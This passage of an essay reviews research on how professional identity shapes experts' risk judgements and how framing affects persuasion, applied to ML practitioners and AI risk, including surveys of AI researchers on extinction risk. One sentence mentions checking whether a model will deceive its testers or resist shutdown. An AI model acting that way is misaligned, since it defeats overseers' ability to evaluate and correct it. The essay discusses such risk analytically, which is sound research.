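Selection of this kind can explain much of what surveys of experts have found. Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things, so chemical risk is within their field. For *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology and found differences between those who worked in industry, universities and government. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes towards chemicals than those in universities. In *Intuitive toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) describe a Canadian survey that linked toxicologists' technical judgements to their employer, gender and worldview.

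Toxicologists in industry could be more likely than academic ones to think a chemical is safe even if working for a chemical company made no one reason defensively, because people's views can affect which jobs they take. Suppose that 200 toxicology students are about to graduate, and that half of them think a certain pesticide is safe. Of the 100 who think it safe, 70 take jobs in industry and 30 go to universities. For the 100 who think it dangerous, the numbers are reversed. If nobody ever changes their mind, a survey would find that 70 percent of industry toxicologists think the pesticide is safe, compared with 30 percent of academic ones.

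Toxicologists' experience at work may also differ. Those in industry may mostly work on products that turn out to be safe enough to sell, while those in universities may more often study known poisons. Both groups could be generalising sensibly from what they have seen. To separate selection from the effects of the job, researchers would need to survey the same people about their views as students, before their first job, and again some years later.

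Toxicologists in the American survey were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. British toxicologists had doubts about this too, especially for cancer, but were still fairly confident that experts could assess human risks accurately. When an important method is unreliable, experts have to rely more on personal judgement, so their values and loyalties can have more influence on the answer.

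The Canadian survey suggests that training can make people more consistent. Members of the public had little confidence in animal studies generally but great confidence in those that found evidence of cancer, so they seem to have judged the method partly by whether its results were alarming. Many toxicologists doubted that much could be learned about people from animal studies, including those that found evidence of cancer.

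Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Physicists might be protecting a technology their field created. They might also know more about reactors, while biologists know more about what radiation does to living tissue.

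However, life scientists also saw greater environmental risks in general, which physicists' loyalty to nuclear power would not easily explain. More likely, students who already worry about the environment are more inclined to choose biology than physics, though studying living things could also make people worry more about them.

Oil is a large part of the economy in Alberta, Canada, so engineers there may have financial and professional reasons to doubt that fossil fuels are dangerous. In *Science or Science Fiction?*, Lefsrud and Meyer (2012) analysed survey responses from 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in the province and identified five positions on climate change. Despite working in an oil province, the largest group, 36 percent, strongly believed that climate change was happening. The researchers labelled this position "comply with Kyoto", after the international treaty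 on emissions.

Some respondents did behave as identity threat would predict. According to the University of Alberta's *Survey reveals fault lines in climate change debate* (2013), they used their education to present themselves as climate experts and attacked the credibility of people who disagreed, including members of their own profession. But people also question their opponents' credentials when they sincerely think them unqualified. Selection could again explain some of the pattern, since engineers who think oil is ruining the climate have a good reason to work in another industry.

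Climate science is also outside most engineers' expertise, although geoscientists may know a lot about the climate's history. The Alberta survey is therefore closer to asking judges about global warming than to asking them about law. In *Risk Management Approach Could Motivate Climate Change Action* (2013), Lefsrud and Meyer suggest that campaigners might achieve more by persuading businesses to prepare for possible regulation than by arguing over the science. They infer this from the survey, which did not compare the effects of the two messages.

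### Is AI risk within ML practitioners' expertise?

Kahan's team think their results are a reason to doubt that identity distorts climate scientists' judgement within their own field, though they say a study of the scientists themselves would be better evidence. Whether the same reasoning applies to ML practitioners depends on whether AI risk falls within their trained judgement, as a legal problem does for a judge, or outside it, as global warming does for a judge.

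The case for counting the judgment of AI risk as part of machine learning practitioners' expertise is that AI risk arguments depend on claims about how machine learning works. One such claim is that a system trained on an imperfect measure of what its designers want will exploit the difference. Practitioners have seen this happen in some cases and not in others. When they change what a system is rewarded for, they often learn within hours or days whether the change worked. They are usually better than outsiders at telling a lasting tendency from a bug or a badly designed test. If an argument relies on a false assumption about training, they are the most likely to notice. Their objection would then deserve some of the respect people give a judge's reading of a statute, and so would their agreement if they found the assumption sound.

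The case against deferring to technical experts on AI risk is that AI risk arguments end in forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, and about what companies, governments and users will do with them. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing whether a company will delay a profitable release because of a worrying test, or whether rival countries will agree to slow down. Experts also have no earlier cases of human extinction or permanent loss of control to learn from, whereas doctors can learn to recognise a disease from thousands of earlier cases.

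Practitioners also get very little feedback on forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one practitioner thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 50 years, and another thinks there is a 1 percent chance. If both spread the risk evenly over the period, the first expects a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in the first five years, and the second expects 0.1 percent. If those years pass safely, the likelihood ratio of the first forecast to the second is 0.98/0.999, so an observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the first a probability of 49.5 percent. On Margolis's theory, experts need to review their successes and failures to keep their judgement accurate, but these practitioners would learn almost nothing from five safe years, and a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

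Practitioners can get faster feedback by predicting nearer events, such as whether the next model will deceive its testers or resist shutdown. A good record on such questions would be a reason to take someone's longer-term forecasts more seriously. But two people could predict the next model's behaviour perfectly and still disagree about whether such faults will become easier or harder to correct as models become more capable.

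Agreement among experts also means less in forecasting than in law. If nearly all judges would read a statute the same way, that reading is correct largely because they agree, but ML practitioners could all agree about the chance of an AI catastrophe and still be wrong.

AI risk arguments are probably partly within ML practitioners' expertise. The claims about training are mostly inside it, and the final forecast is mostly outside it. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values and ideologies influence scientists too, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. A practitioner's training may therefore offer good protection from bias when they judge whether an experiment shows deception, but little when they estimate the chance of human extinction. For that estimate, training is not a strong reason to assume that practitioners are unbiased, whether they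 think catastrophe likely or dismiss it, though neither group is necessarily biased.

The same expert can be impartial about one part of a question and not about another. Kahan and colleagues describe a study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci of how judges treated research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics did not affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did affect whether they thought the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan's team don't count the second result as bias, because the constitutional question properly involves moral judgement. Likewise, two AI practitioners could agree about every experiment and the probability of a catastrophe, yet disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify the risk.

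If professional training protects ML practitioners from identity-driven reasoning, as it seems to protect judges, those who disagree about catastrophe should still agree about most of the technical evidence. A researcher could test this with the kind of experiment Kahan proposes. Practitioners on both sides would predict what behaviour a training method would produce, and the question would vary only in whether the answer was said to support warnings or reassurance about AI risk. If that changed their technical answers, identity would be affecting their judgement even within their own field. If it changed only their forecasts, the result would be harder to interpret, because practitioners could have a legitimate reason to revise a forecast after learning what a finding supports.

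## Experiments comparing confrontational and identity-affirming messages

If training gives ML practitioners little protection from bias when they forecast a catastrophe, the way an argument is presented could affect how they respond to it. Identity-affirming framing means presenting a risk through the audience's values, skills, trusted colleagues or preferred solutions. Confrontational framing means blaming or alarming the audience, or telling them bluntly that their work is dangerous.

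The labels "confrontational" and "identity-affirming" each cover several treatments. A speaker can affirm engineers by telling them that the danger calls for better engineering, by having a fellow engineer make the case, or by appealing to something engineers care about, such as careful testing. A speaker can confront them by accusing them of recklessness, describing extinction in detail, ordering them to stop, or criticising their profession as an outsider. Some talks do both, such as a terrifying lecture by a respected engineer. Evidence about one treatment may not apply to another with the same label.

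Researchers have also measured different outcomes. Some asked whether people liked the message or the speaker, some whether people changed a belief, and some whether people then acted differently. One of these can happen without the others. A practitioner might enjoy a talk on AI risk without changing their opinion, or resent the speaker and still run an extra safety test.

### A solution the audience likes

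If some people resist climate science because they expect it to justify restrictions on industry, they may accept it more readily when they hear of a remedy that industry could build. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reports an experiment testing this on about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England. Everyone read about a study which found that carbon dioxide would stay in the air longer than scientists had thought. Before that, one group read a news story in which scientists responded to the study by calling for stricter limits on emissions. A second group read that scientists wanted more investment in geoengineering, meaning large technological projects to offset global warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. A control group read about traffic lights.

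Hierarchical individualists rated the carbon dioxide study 0.17 points more valid on a standardised scale after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 points less valid. Both groups moved towards the middle, so their disagreement shrank. Participants had little reason to judge the study differently after the two stories, because neither policy makes it any more accurate.

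The geoengineering story did not reduce disagreement compared with the story about traffic lights. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that an unwelcome solution can increase polarisation, as it did among the Americans, than that a welcome one can reduce it. Which story people read did not significantly affect how much the two groups disagreed about the danger of climate change itself, although average concern was slightly higher (by 0.13 points) after the geoengineering story than in the control group.

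The geologist and blogger Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the experiment had a false premise because its news story misrepresented scientific opinion about geoengineering. A similar objection would apply to telling ML practitioners that better engineering will certainly solve AI risk. They might welcome the message, but it would make the danger seem smaller than the speaker believes it is.

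Other experiments also suggest that solutions affect how people judge a problem. Rode and Ditto's review of climate messages, *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, describes one in which Republicans were less sceptical about climate change after reading about a free-market solution than after reading about government regulation. In another, calling a charge a "carbon offset" instead of a "carbon tax" removed the political divide over a proposed regulation. However, the second result concerns support for a policy, and a person can dislike taxes without doubting the climate science.

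In a mixed audience, an AI risk argument that emphasises technical fixes might reassure practitioners who dislike regulation but make those who want regulation more doubtful, just as the geoengineering story made egalitarian communitarians more doubtful.

### Messengers from the audience's own side

Kahan's team had earlier varied the messenger in an experiment on vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Of 1,538 American adults, 254 gave their opinions without reading any arguments, and 252 read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against. The other 1,032 read the same two arguments, each from an invented expert whose photograph and book titles made his values obvious. The researchers randomly matched experts with arguments. The table gives estimated ratings of the vaccine's risk, from 1 to 4.

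| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| The argument they were inclined to accept, from an expert who shared their values, and the other from an opponent | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same arguments with the experts swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
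| Arguments from experts whose values were equally close to their own | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Swapping the experts cut the gap between the groups from 0.83 to 0.16, as small as the gap among people who had read nothing. Both groups still thought the vaccine riskier than those people did, so the swap reduced their disagreement but not how much the arguments alarmed them overall. The figures for the experts come from a statistical model that assumed shared values influenced everyone equally, which is partly why the groups' movements were equal and opposite. Comparisons with participants who saw no experts are also less secure, because those participants answered four months earlier.

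Kahan's team advise against recruiting unexpected messengers to make an argument, because an audience that suspects manipulation may trust the argument less. They give the example of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas who ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. His support might have reassured conservatives, but then it emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer had given money to his campaign. The researchers would prefer that people with varied values argue sincerely on both sides.

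A Republican politician who accepts climate science can provide better evidence than an opponent would, as can a mainstream economist who criticises mainstream economics. In an online experiment, about 1,300 Americans read a Republican senator's claim that human-caused warming was untrue. Some then read a nearly identically worded correction from scientists, Democrats or other Republicans. The Republicans' corrections were the most persuasive overall.

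A pilot for that experiment, with 969 participants, suggests how much the source of a correction mattered to Republican readers. On a ten-point scale, their belief that climate change exists averaged 6.4 with no correction, 6.5 with a correction from Democrats, 7.2 with one from the United Nations' climate panel and 7.6 with one from Republicans. Corrections from Republicans clearly did better than those from Democrats. Their advantage over the climate panel's could easily have been chance, since each group had only about 50 members. The pilot's corrections also differed in wording. Republican readers' belief that humans cause the warming rose from 5.4 to 6.2 after a Republican correction, which could also have been chance.

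The vaccine experiment suggests that if ML practitioners listen to a colleague more than to a philosopher, shared values are one reason. The climate pilot, however, does not rule out that expertise alone would have been enough.

### Appeals to shared values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2013 that describing pollution as contamination, which appeals to the value of purity, brought conservatives' environmental attitudes much closer to those of liberals.

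Later tests have been less encouraging. *Green and Good?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 715 American adults read climate messages with one of five moral themes. Messages that matched a reader's own values did not seem more effective or increase support for climate policy, but mismatched messages seemed less effective. In another preregistered experiment, messages about values that conservatives tend to emphasise, such as group loyalty, did not reduce the political divide in people's interest in environmental action or their intention to take it.

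Some failures may result from misjudging the audience. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red, blue, and morally alike* that moral reframing of climate change works when communicators avoid incorrect assumptions. A speaker who praises progress because they think ML practitioners mainly value it may be addressing people who care more about rigour or helping patients. The mismatch in *Green and Good?* suggests that a wrong guess could be worse than not reframing the message.

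The most serious evidence against brief affirming messages comes from *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2025), which tested five ways of increasing conservatives' trust in scientists in a study of 7,800 Americans. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the study before anyone knew the results. This guards against the publication bias that may have exaggerated many earlier findings.

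The five messages covered a range of ways to affirm an audience. According to PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*, one presented scientists as people who share conservative values such as tradition and patriotism, and another emphasised science's contribution to economic prosperity. CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests* reports that the researchers also showed participants conservative scientists and findings that fitted conservative beliefs. None of the five messages made conservatives trust scientists more.

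Gligorić and colleagues conclude that trust in scientists is a fairly stable attitude that would take longer and more elaborate efforts to change. In the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025), Rutjens says these efforts should show people what science can contribute to their own lives.

This result is compatible with the HPV experiment because the two measured different things. Kahan's participants judged the risks of one vaccine that many probably knew little about. Gligorić's participants judged whole professions, and a short message had to outweigh what they had heard about scientists over many years. An AI safety researcher who begins a talk by praising machine learning is therefore unlikely to make practitioners trust AI safety researchers in general. The praise might still lead practitioners to consider one argument more fairly, but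 the evidence for that comes from older studies without the same protection against publication bias.

### Video-game players and unwelcome research

People who love video games may be the closest parallel to ML practitioners in these experiments, because the unwelcome finding is that a technology they value does harm. In *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015) recruited 655 people who had played video games in the past year through a university mailing list in Germany. Each read summaries of two studies, one finding that violent games make players more aggressive and one finding that they don't. Participants could like or dislike each study and write comments, supposedly to help choose studies for a new blog. One study measured behaviour and the other used brain scans, and the researchers varied which method went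 with which result, so a weakness in one method could not explain people's preferences.

The more strongly participants identified as gamers, the more negatively they rated the threatening study (a correlation of 0.29). Identification was almost unrelated to ratings of the reassuring study (−0.04). Strong identifiers also criticised the threatening study's methods more often, for example by complaining that it had too few participants, although this correlation was only 0.16. Their comments resembled ordinary scientific criticism, and some may have been correct. Nauroth and colleagues acknowledge that scientists dispute the effects of violent games.

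Devoted gamers could also have had more reason than others to think the games harmless. *Gamers against science* (Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2014) reported three earlier studies in which players' existing attitudes and habits did not explain the effect of identification. The effect arose partly because strong identifiers felt that the research stigmatised gamers, and partly because they were angry. They also extended their criticism from a single study to the whole field of research on violent games. These findings make identity threat a plausible explanation, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to be gamers, so strong and weak identifiers may have differed in unmeasured ways.

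The 2015 article also reports an experiment on reducing the hostility, in which participants read about threatening research and then affirmed either gamers as a group or themselves as individuals. Participants who identified strongly as gamers were still more likely to post discrediting comments after affirming themselves, but not after affirming the group. If ML practitioners hear an AI risk argument as an attack on their profession, writing about a personal value such as friendship may not address the threat, and acknowledging the profession's achievements may work better. However, the comments show only a change in behaviour. Gamers who affirmed the group may have remained just as sceptical but felt less need to defend other gamers in public.

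Lynch, Erxleben and Perreault (2023), in *Threat and Enhancement*, compared threatening and affirming messages. Participants read a message that discussed gamers in connection with a mass shooting and either devalued them or raised their status. Those who identified more strongly as gamers reported more negative feelings afterwards. The study compared emotional reactions, which may not predict whether people find the claim about gamers convincing.

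### Criticism from insiders and outsiders

People tend to accept criticism of their group more readily from a member than from an outsider. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues showed this in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002). For example, Australians who read criticism of their country reacted less defensively and liked the critic more if the critic was another Australian.

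People may reject an outsider's criticism because the outsider knows less about the group. Hornsey and Armin Imani tested this in further experiments, published in 2004, by including some foreign critics who had lived in Australia. Participants received these critics no better than foreigners who had not lived there. Their responses depended more on whether they thought the criticism was constructive, meaning that the critic cared about the group and wanted to help it.

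If practitioners react the same way, technical credentials alone may not protect an outside critic of machine learning. A philosopher who learns to train models could still seem hostile, while Hinton and Bengio can criticise a field they helped create. But Hornsey's experiments mainly show how people feel about a critic and the criticism. Someone irritated by an outsider may still remember the argument and look into it later.

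### Forceful wording and alarm

People can resist a message because it sounds like an order. Psychologists call this reactance, Jack Brehm's 1960s term for the urge to regain a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) tested it by giving students health messages about flossing or heavy drinking, in either forceful or milder language. Students who felt that a message threatened their freedom became angrier and thought of more objections, and were then less favourable to its advice.

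Telling ML practitioners that they must stop their research could provoke reactance, even in someone who would have accepted the underlying argument. Reactance is a response to the demand, so a speaker could describe a very large danger and still let listeners decide what to do about it.

Frightening messages may also backfire when they contradict people's belief that the world is orderly and fair. Feinberg and Willer (2011) reasoned that climate disasters contradict this belief because they would hurt innocent people, and that some people might protect it by denying that the disasters will happen. Their paper, *Apocalypse Soon?*, reported two experiments that supported this explanation. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, read an article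 about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the terrible ending increased scepticism and the hopeful one reduced it.

A sample of 97 students is very small for showing that a message's effect depends on people's beliefs. Feinberg and Willer later agreed that their studies were too small. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, proposed replications with 6,860 participants in total, and noted that public opinion about the climate had also changed since the original research. The 2011 experiments are widely cited, but on their own they are a weak reason to avoid alarming people.

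A meta-analysis of 248 samples by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) found that frightening messages were moderately persuasive on average (d = 0.29), and more so when they also told people what they could do. On climate change, Rode and Ditto found mixed results. In some experiments fear increased concern, including among conservatives, while in others hopeful messages worked better.

A hopeful message can also make people less worried, as one would expect if they take it seriously. Rode and Ditto describe an experiment by Hornsey, Kelly Fielding and colleagues in which an optimistic climate message made people more hopeful but lowered their estimate of the risk, and did not make them more motivated to act. A reassuring talk about AI risk could similarly leave practitioners in a better mood but less convinced there is a problem.

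Changing the tone may also make very little difference. *The 2024 State of the Climate Report* described the planet's condition in alarming language. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of “The 2024 State of the Climate”* reports two studies that presented the report's message in different versions, some with more emphasis on what readers could achieve. Attitudes and intentions hardly changed, apart from modest improvements among Democrats.

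### Predicted and actual backfire

A message backfires if it leaves people further from its conclusion than if they had never seen it. Fear of this is a common reason for avoiding unwelcome information. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, tested whether people could predict when messages would backfire.

The researchers started with 3.6 million news articles that mentioned climate change or global warming. From a random sample, they used ratings from online participants to choose 60 articles that seemed most likely to persuade a sceptic. They then asked 795 people to predict how readers would react. Climate advocates expected almost no effect on sceptics (−0.04 standard deviations), and so did people with moderate views (−0.09). Sceptics expected the articles to make other sceptics more opposed (−0.52).

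The team next recruited 1,000 American sceptics. They randomly assigned about two-thirds to read one of the 60 articles and the rest to read an unrelated text on space exploration or education. In the 935 usable responses, the climate articles increased belief in the seriousness of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations. The 35 articles that both advocates and sceptics had expected to backfire were persuasive too. Predictions about individual articles were almost unrelated to how well those articles worked.

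Sceptics were therefore wrong about people who shared their views. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that people may judge their group by its most outspoken members, who tend to be more extreme. Someone who knows ML practitioners' opinions mainly from arguments on social media could make the same mistake, and so could a practitioner. Advocates who advise a gentle tone because they expect a hostile reaction may also be making it.

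Only one of the four outcomes, belief, changed across the whole sample. Participants were no more willing to support climate policies or change their own behaviour, and they donated no more of their bonus to environmental causes. Milder sceptics did become more supportive of climate policies, but the researchers had not planned to compare them with stronger sceptics, so this result needs confirmation. Stronger sceptics changed their beliefs less and showed signs of slightly more negative emotion after reading.

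The articles included statistics, moral arguments and personal stories, and generally did not use very emotional language, so the results do not show how participants would have responded to articles that insulted sceptics. Participants answered straight after reading, when an article's effect is likely to be greatest, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. Neither problem easily explains why everyone's predictions were too pessimistic, unless participants who had privately become more sceptical were hiding it.

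Evidence of backfire elsewhere is mixed. Rode and Ditto mention a few experiments in which conservatives became less convinced, less trusting or more resistant after learning that climate scientists agree, and several in which they did not. These results show that backfire can happen, but not that it is the normal response to unwelcome evidence.

### Confronting people about prejudice

Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark (2006) studied a much more personal kind of confrontation in *Standing Up for a Change*. Participants read short descriptions alongside photographs and guessed about the people shown. The task encouraged some stereotyped guesses about Black people. Another person, secretly working with the researchers, then criticised participants for these guesses, either calmly or with more hostility.

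Confronted participants felt bad about themselves and disliked the person who had criticised them, especially if the criticism was hostile. But they gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards than participants who were not confronted. Hostile criticism was as effective as calm criticism, and whether the critic was Black or white made no difference. In a further experiment, confronted participants also expressed less prejudiced attitudes.

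In these experiments, discomfort did not stop people from changing and may have helped them change. If the researchers had measured only how much participants liked their critic, they would have concluded that confrontation failed.

There are two reasons to expect ML practitioners to react differently. First, most people think racial prejudice is wrong, so the critic was pointing out that participants had fallen short of a standard they accepted, whereas a practitioner who thinks AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely does not accept that building AI violates any standard. Second, participants only had to be more careful with their next answers, while a practitioner might have to abandon a project or a career.

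A confrontation would resemble the experiment more closely if it concerned a norm that practitioners already accept. For example, a colleague could say, "You told everyone this model was safe, but you didn't run the test." Someone sceptical of extinction risk might find this embarrassing and run the test next time without changing their mind about the risk.

### Direct comparisons of many messages

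Comparing one study's affirming message with another study's frightening message is unreliable, because the participants and questions were different. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing many messages on the same population and measuring the same outcomes. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports on such a comparison, which nearly 250 researchers conducted with more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries.

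*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), a study led by Madalina Vlasceanu and Kimberly Doell, tested 11 approaches. The most effective approach differed for each outcome. Making climate change feel close to home increased belief the most, by 2.3 percent, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 percent. Messages designed to cause negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1 percent.

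The researchers also gave participants a tedious task that generated donations to plant trees. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees people earned, and several reduced it. The effects also occurred mainly among people who were not already sceptical. An alarming message about AI might therefore be shared widely by people who already worry about it without reaching the practitioners it was meant to persuade.

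*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 messages among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message emphasised that people can achieve a lot by acting together and that doing so feels good, and it increased some forms of advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. An appeal to the purity of America's natural wonders, contributed by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague, was also among the most effective and worked even among Republicans. This is better evidence for moral reframing than the small studies that first supported it, at least for encouraging people to act.

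*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared a plain message with a more alarming one. Some of its 10,527 participants were told that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and others were also told that scientists agree that this is a crisis. The plain message improved people's knowledge of what scientists think (d = 0.47) but only slightly increased their own belief in climate change (d = 0.06 to 0.10), and it had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding the claim about a crisis neither helped nor caused a backlash. People with right-leaning views or little trust in climate scientists responded more than others, perhaps because they had more to learn about the consensus.

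Expert agreement would be harder to use in an AI risk argument, since AI experts disagree about catastrophe.

### Comparing the results by outcome

The table includes plain unwelcome information as a separate approach, because a speaker can present an argument without either flattering or attacking the audience.

| Outcome | Identity-affirming messages | Plain unwelcome information | Confrontational messages |
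|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the message or speaker | People prefer critics from their own group; matching moral themes brought no gain in *Green and Good?* | Little emotional reaction among most climate sceptics | Forceful wording and hostile criticism cause anger or dislike |
| Changing a belief | Republican corrections helped; Gligorić and colleagues' five messages did not increase trust in scientists | Sceptics' belief rose by 0.23 standard deviations in Tohidi and colleagues' experiment | Fear has mixed results for the climate; the word "crisis" added nothing |
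| Changing conduct | Affirming gamers as a group weakened the link between identity and hostile comments; some messages increased climate advocacy | No change in donations | Confrontation reduced stereotyped answers; negative emotion increased willingness to share information |

The clearest advantage of affirming messages is that people feel better about the speaker. This could matter to someone who needs to work with practitioners for years, because people may avoid a colleague they find insulting. It matters less for a single article or lecture, where the audience can dislike the author or speaker and still be persuaded.

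If the aim is to change beliefs, these results give little reason to prefer affirming messages to a plain statement of the evidence. The increase of 0.23 standard deviations among climate sceptics is small by the usual standard, but it came from ordinary news articles that weren't tailored to their identities. No experiment here compared plain and affirming versions of one argument among the same sceptics and found a large advantage for the affirming version. The geoengineering experiment came closest to this comparison, and its affirming story reduced disagreement no more than a story about traffic lights did.

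The effects on behaviour depend heavily on how demanding the action is. Both affirming and confrontational approaches have increased behaviour that takes little effort, such as sharing a post or giving a less prejudiced answer. Neither has worked well for more demanding actions, such as the tree-planting task. Delaying a profitable release or leaving a job would demand far more of an ML practitioner than anything participants had to do in these experiments.

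Hostility is the easiest part of confrontation to drop. In the prejudice experiments, calm critics changed people's behaviour as much as hostile ones did and were disliked less. These results don't support dropping the criticism itself, because participants who weren't criticised kept giving more stereotyped answers than those who were.

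## Surveys and interviews of machine-learning researchers

The best way to present an AI risk argument to ML practitioners depends partly on what they already believe. The results of two of the largest surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict. In one, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable was 5 percent, which suggests that many researchers take the danger seriously. In the other, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

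### How both surveys can be right

The 5 percent comes from an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because some respondents gave much higher probabilities. Half of the answers were 5 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent.

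The 3 percent figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study of 4,260 survey responses from people who had recently published AI papers. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories, and the most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent).

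Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of answers, but the team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately. AI risk arguments cover all three subjects, which together account for at most 8.4 percent of answers, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is a small minority, though possibly almost as many people as named misinformation.

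Asking researchers what worries them most doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. If 100 researchers all thought AI had a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction, and all had already seen it produce convincing fake news, every one of them could honestly name misinformation as their greatest worry. A survey would then show that nobody was most worried about extinction. O'Donovan's team present their 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. The figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but not how many consider it a serious possibility.

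The London survey also found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. This is harder to reconcile with a 5 percent risk of extinction, because few people would knowingly accept that risk in return for better schools and hospitals. Some researchers may expect AI to prevent other disasters. Others may not attach much weight to a probability they had to produce on the spot for a questionnaire, in which case the 5 percent is a poor guide to what they expect. The two teams also surveyed different people at different times, which could explain part of the difference.

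### The dispute over the AI Impacts questions

Some researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task.

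An assumption like that can greatly change an answer. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 30 percent chance that they would cause a catastrophe if they did, should put the overall risk at 3 percent. If the question assumes the machines will exist, the same researcher should answer 30 percent. The question behind the median of 5 percent did not contain this assumption, so Dietterich's objection applies more to other parts of the survey than to its most famous result.

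Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without describing how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Respondents who imagined different AI systems could therefore give different estimates without disagreeing. He also thought vague talk of extinction distracted people from more urgent problems.

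Asking about extinction may also suggest that it is a realistic prospect. Phrasing can greatly change estimates of very unlikely events. In one forecasting project, the general public's median estimate of existential risk was 5 percent with one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million with another. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so their estimates may vary less with phrasing, but like the public they have no experience of human extinction to draw on.

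The sample could be biased too. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. If sceptics like Dietterich were more likely to decline than worried researchers, the estimates would be too high. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that it attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of around 50 percent when the organisers of an event at Harvard University put a similar question to their self-selected audience.

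Critics also mention that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that considers AI one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI-caused extinction, and that people should know whether researchers worry about it. Her funding is a reason to check the questions, but readers can examine their wording without trusting her. The London team has a viewpoint as well. In its paper, it calls existential risks speculative and argues that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

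The critics' objections do not look much like a defence of the AI industry. Van Erven was worried about the harm AI is doing now, and Mitchell wanted the survey to include more people who study such harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe long-running tension between AI ethics, which has mostly studied injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety, which tries to anticipate the risks of more capable systems. Researchers in AI ethics could reject an AI risk argument out of loyalty to their own camp, but that camp also criticises AI developers. An identity-based explanation limited to pride in building AI would therefore not cover these researchers.

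### Surveys carried out in 2025 and 2026

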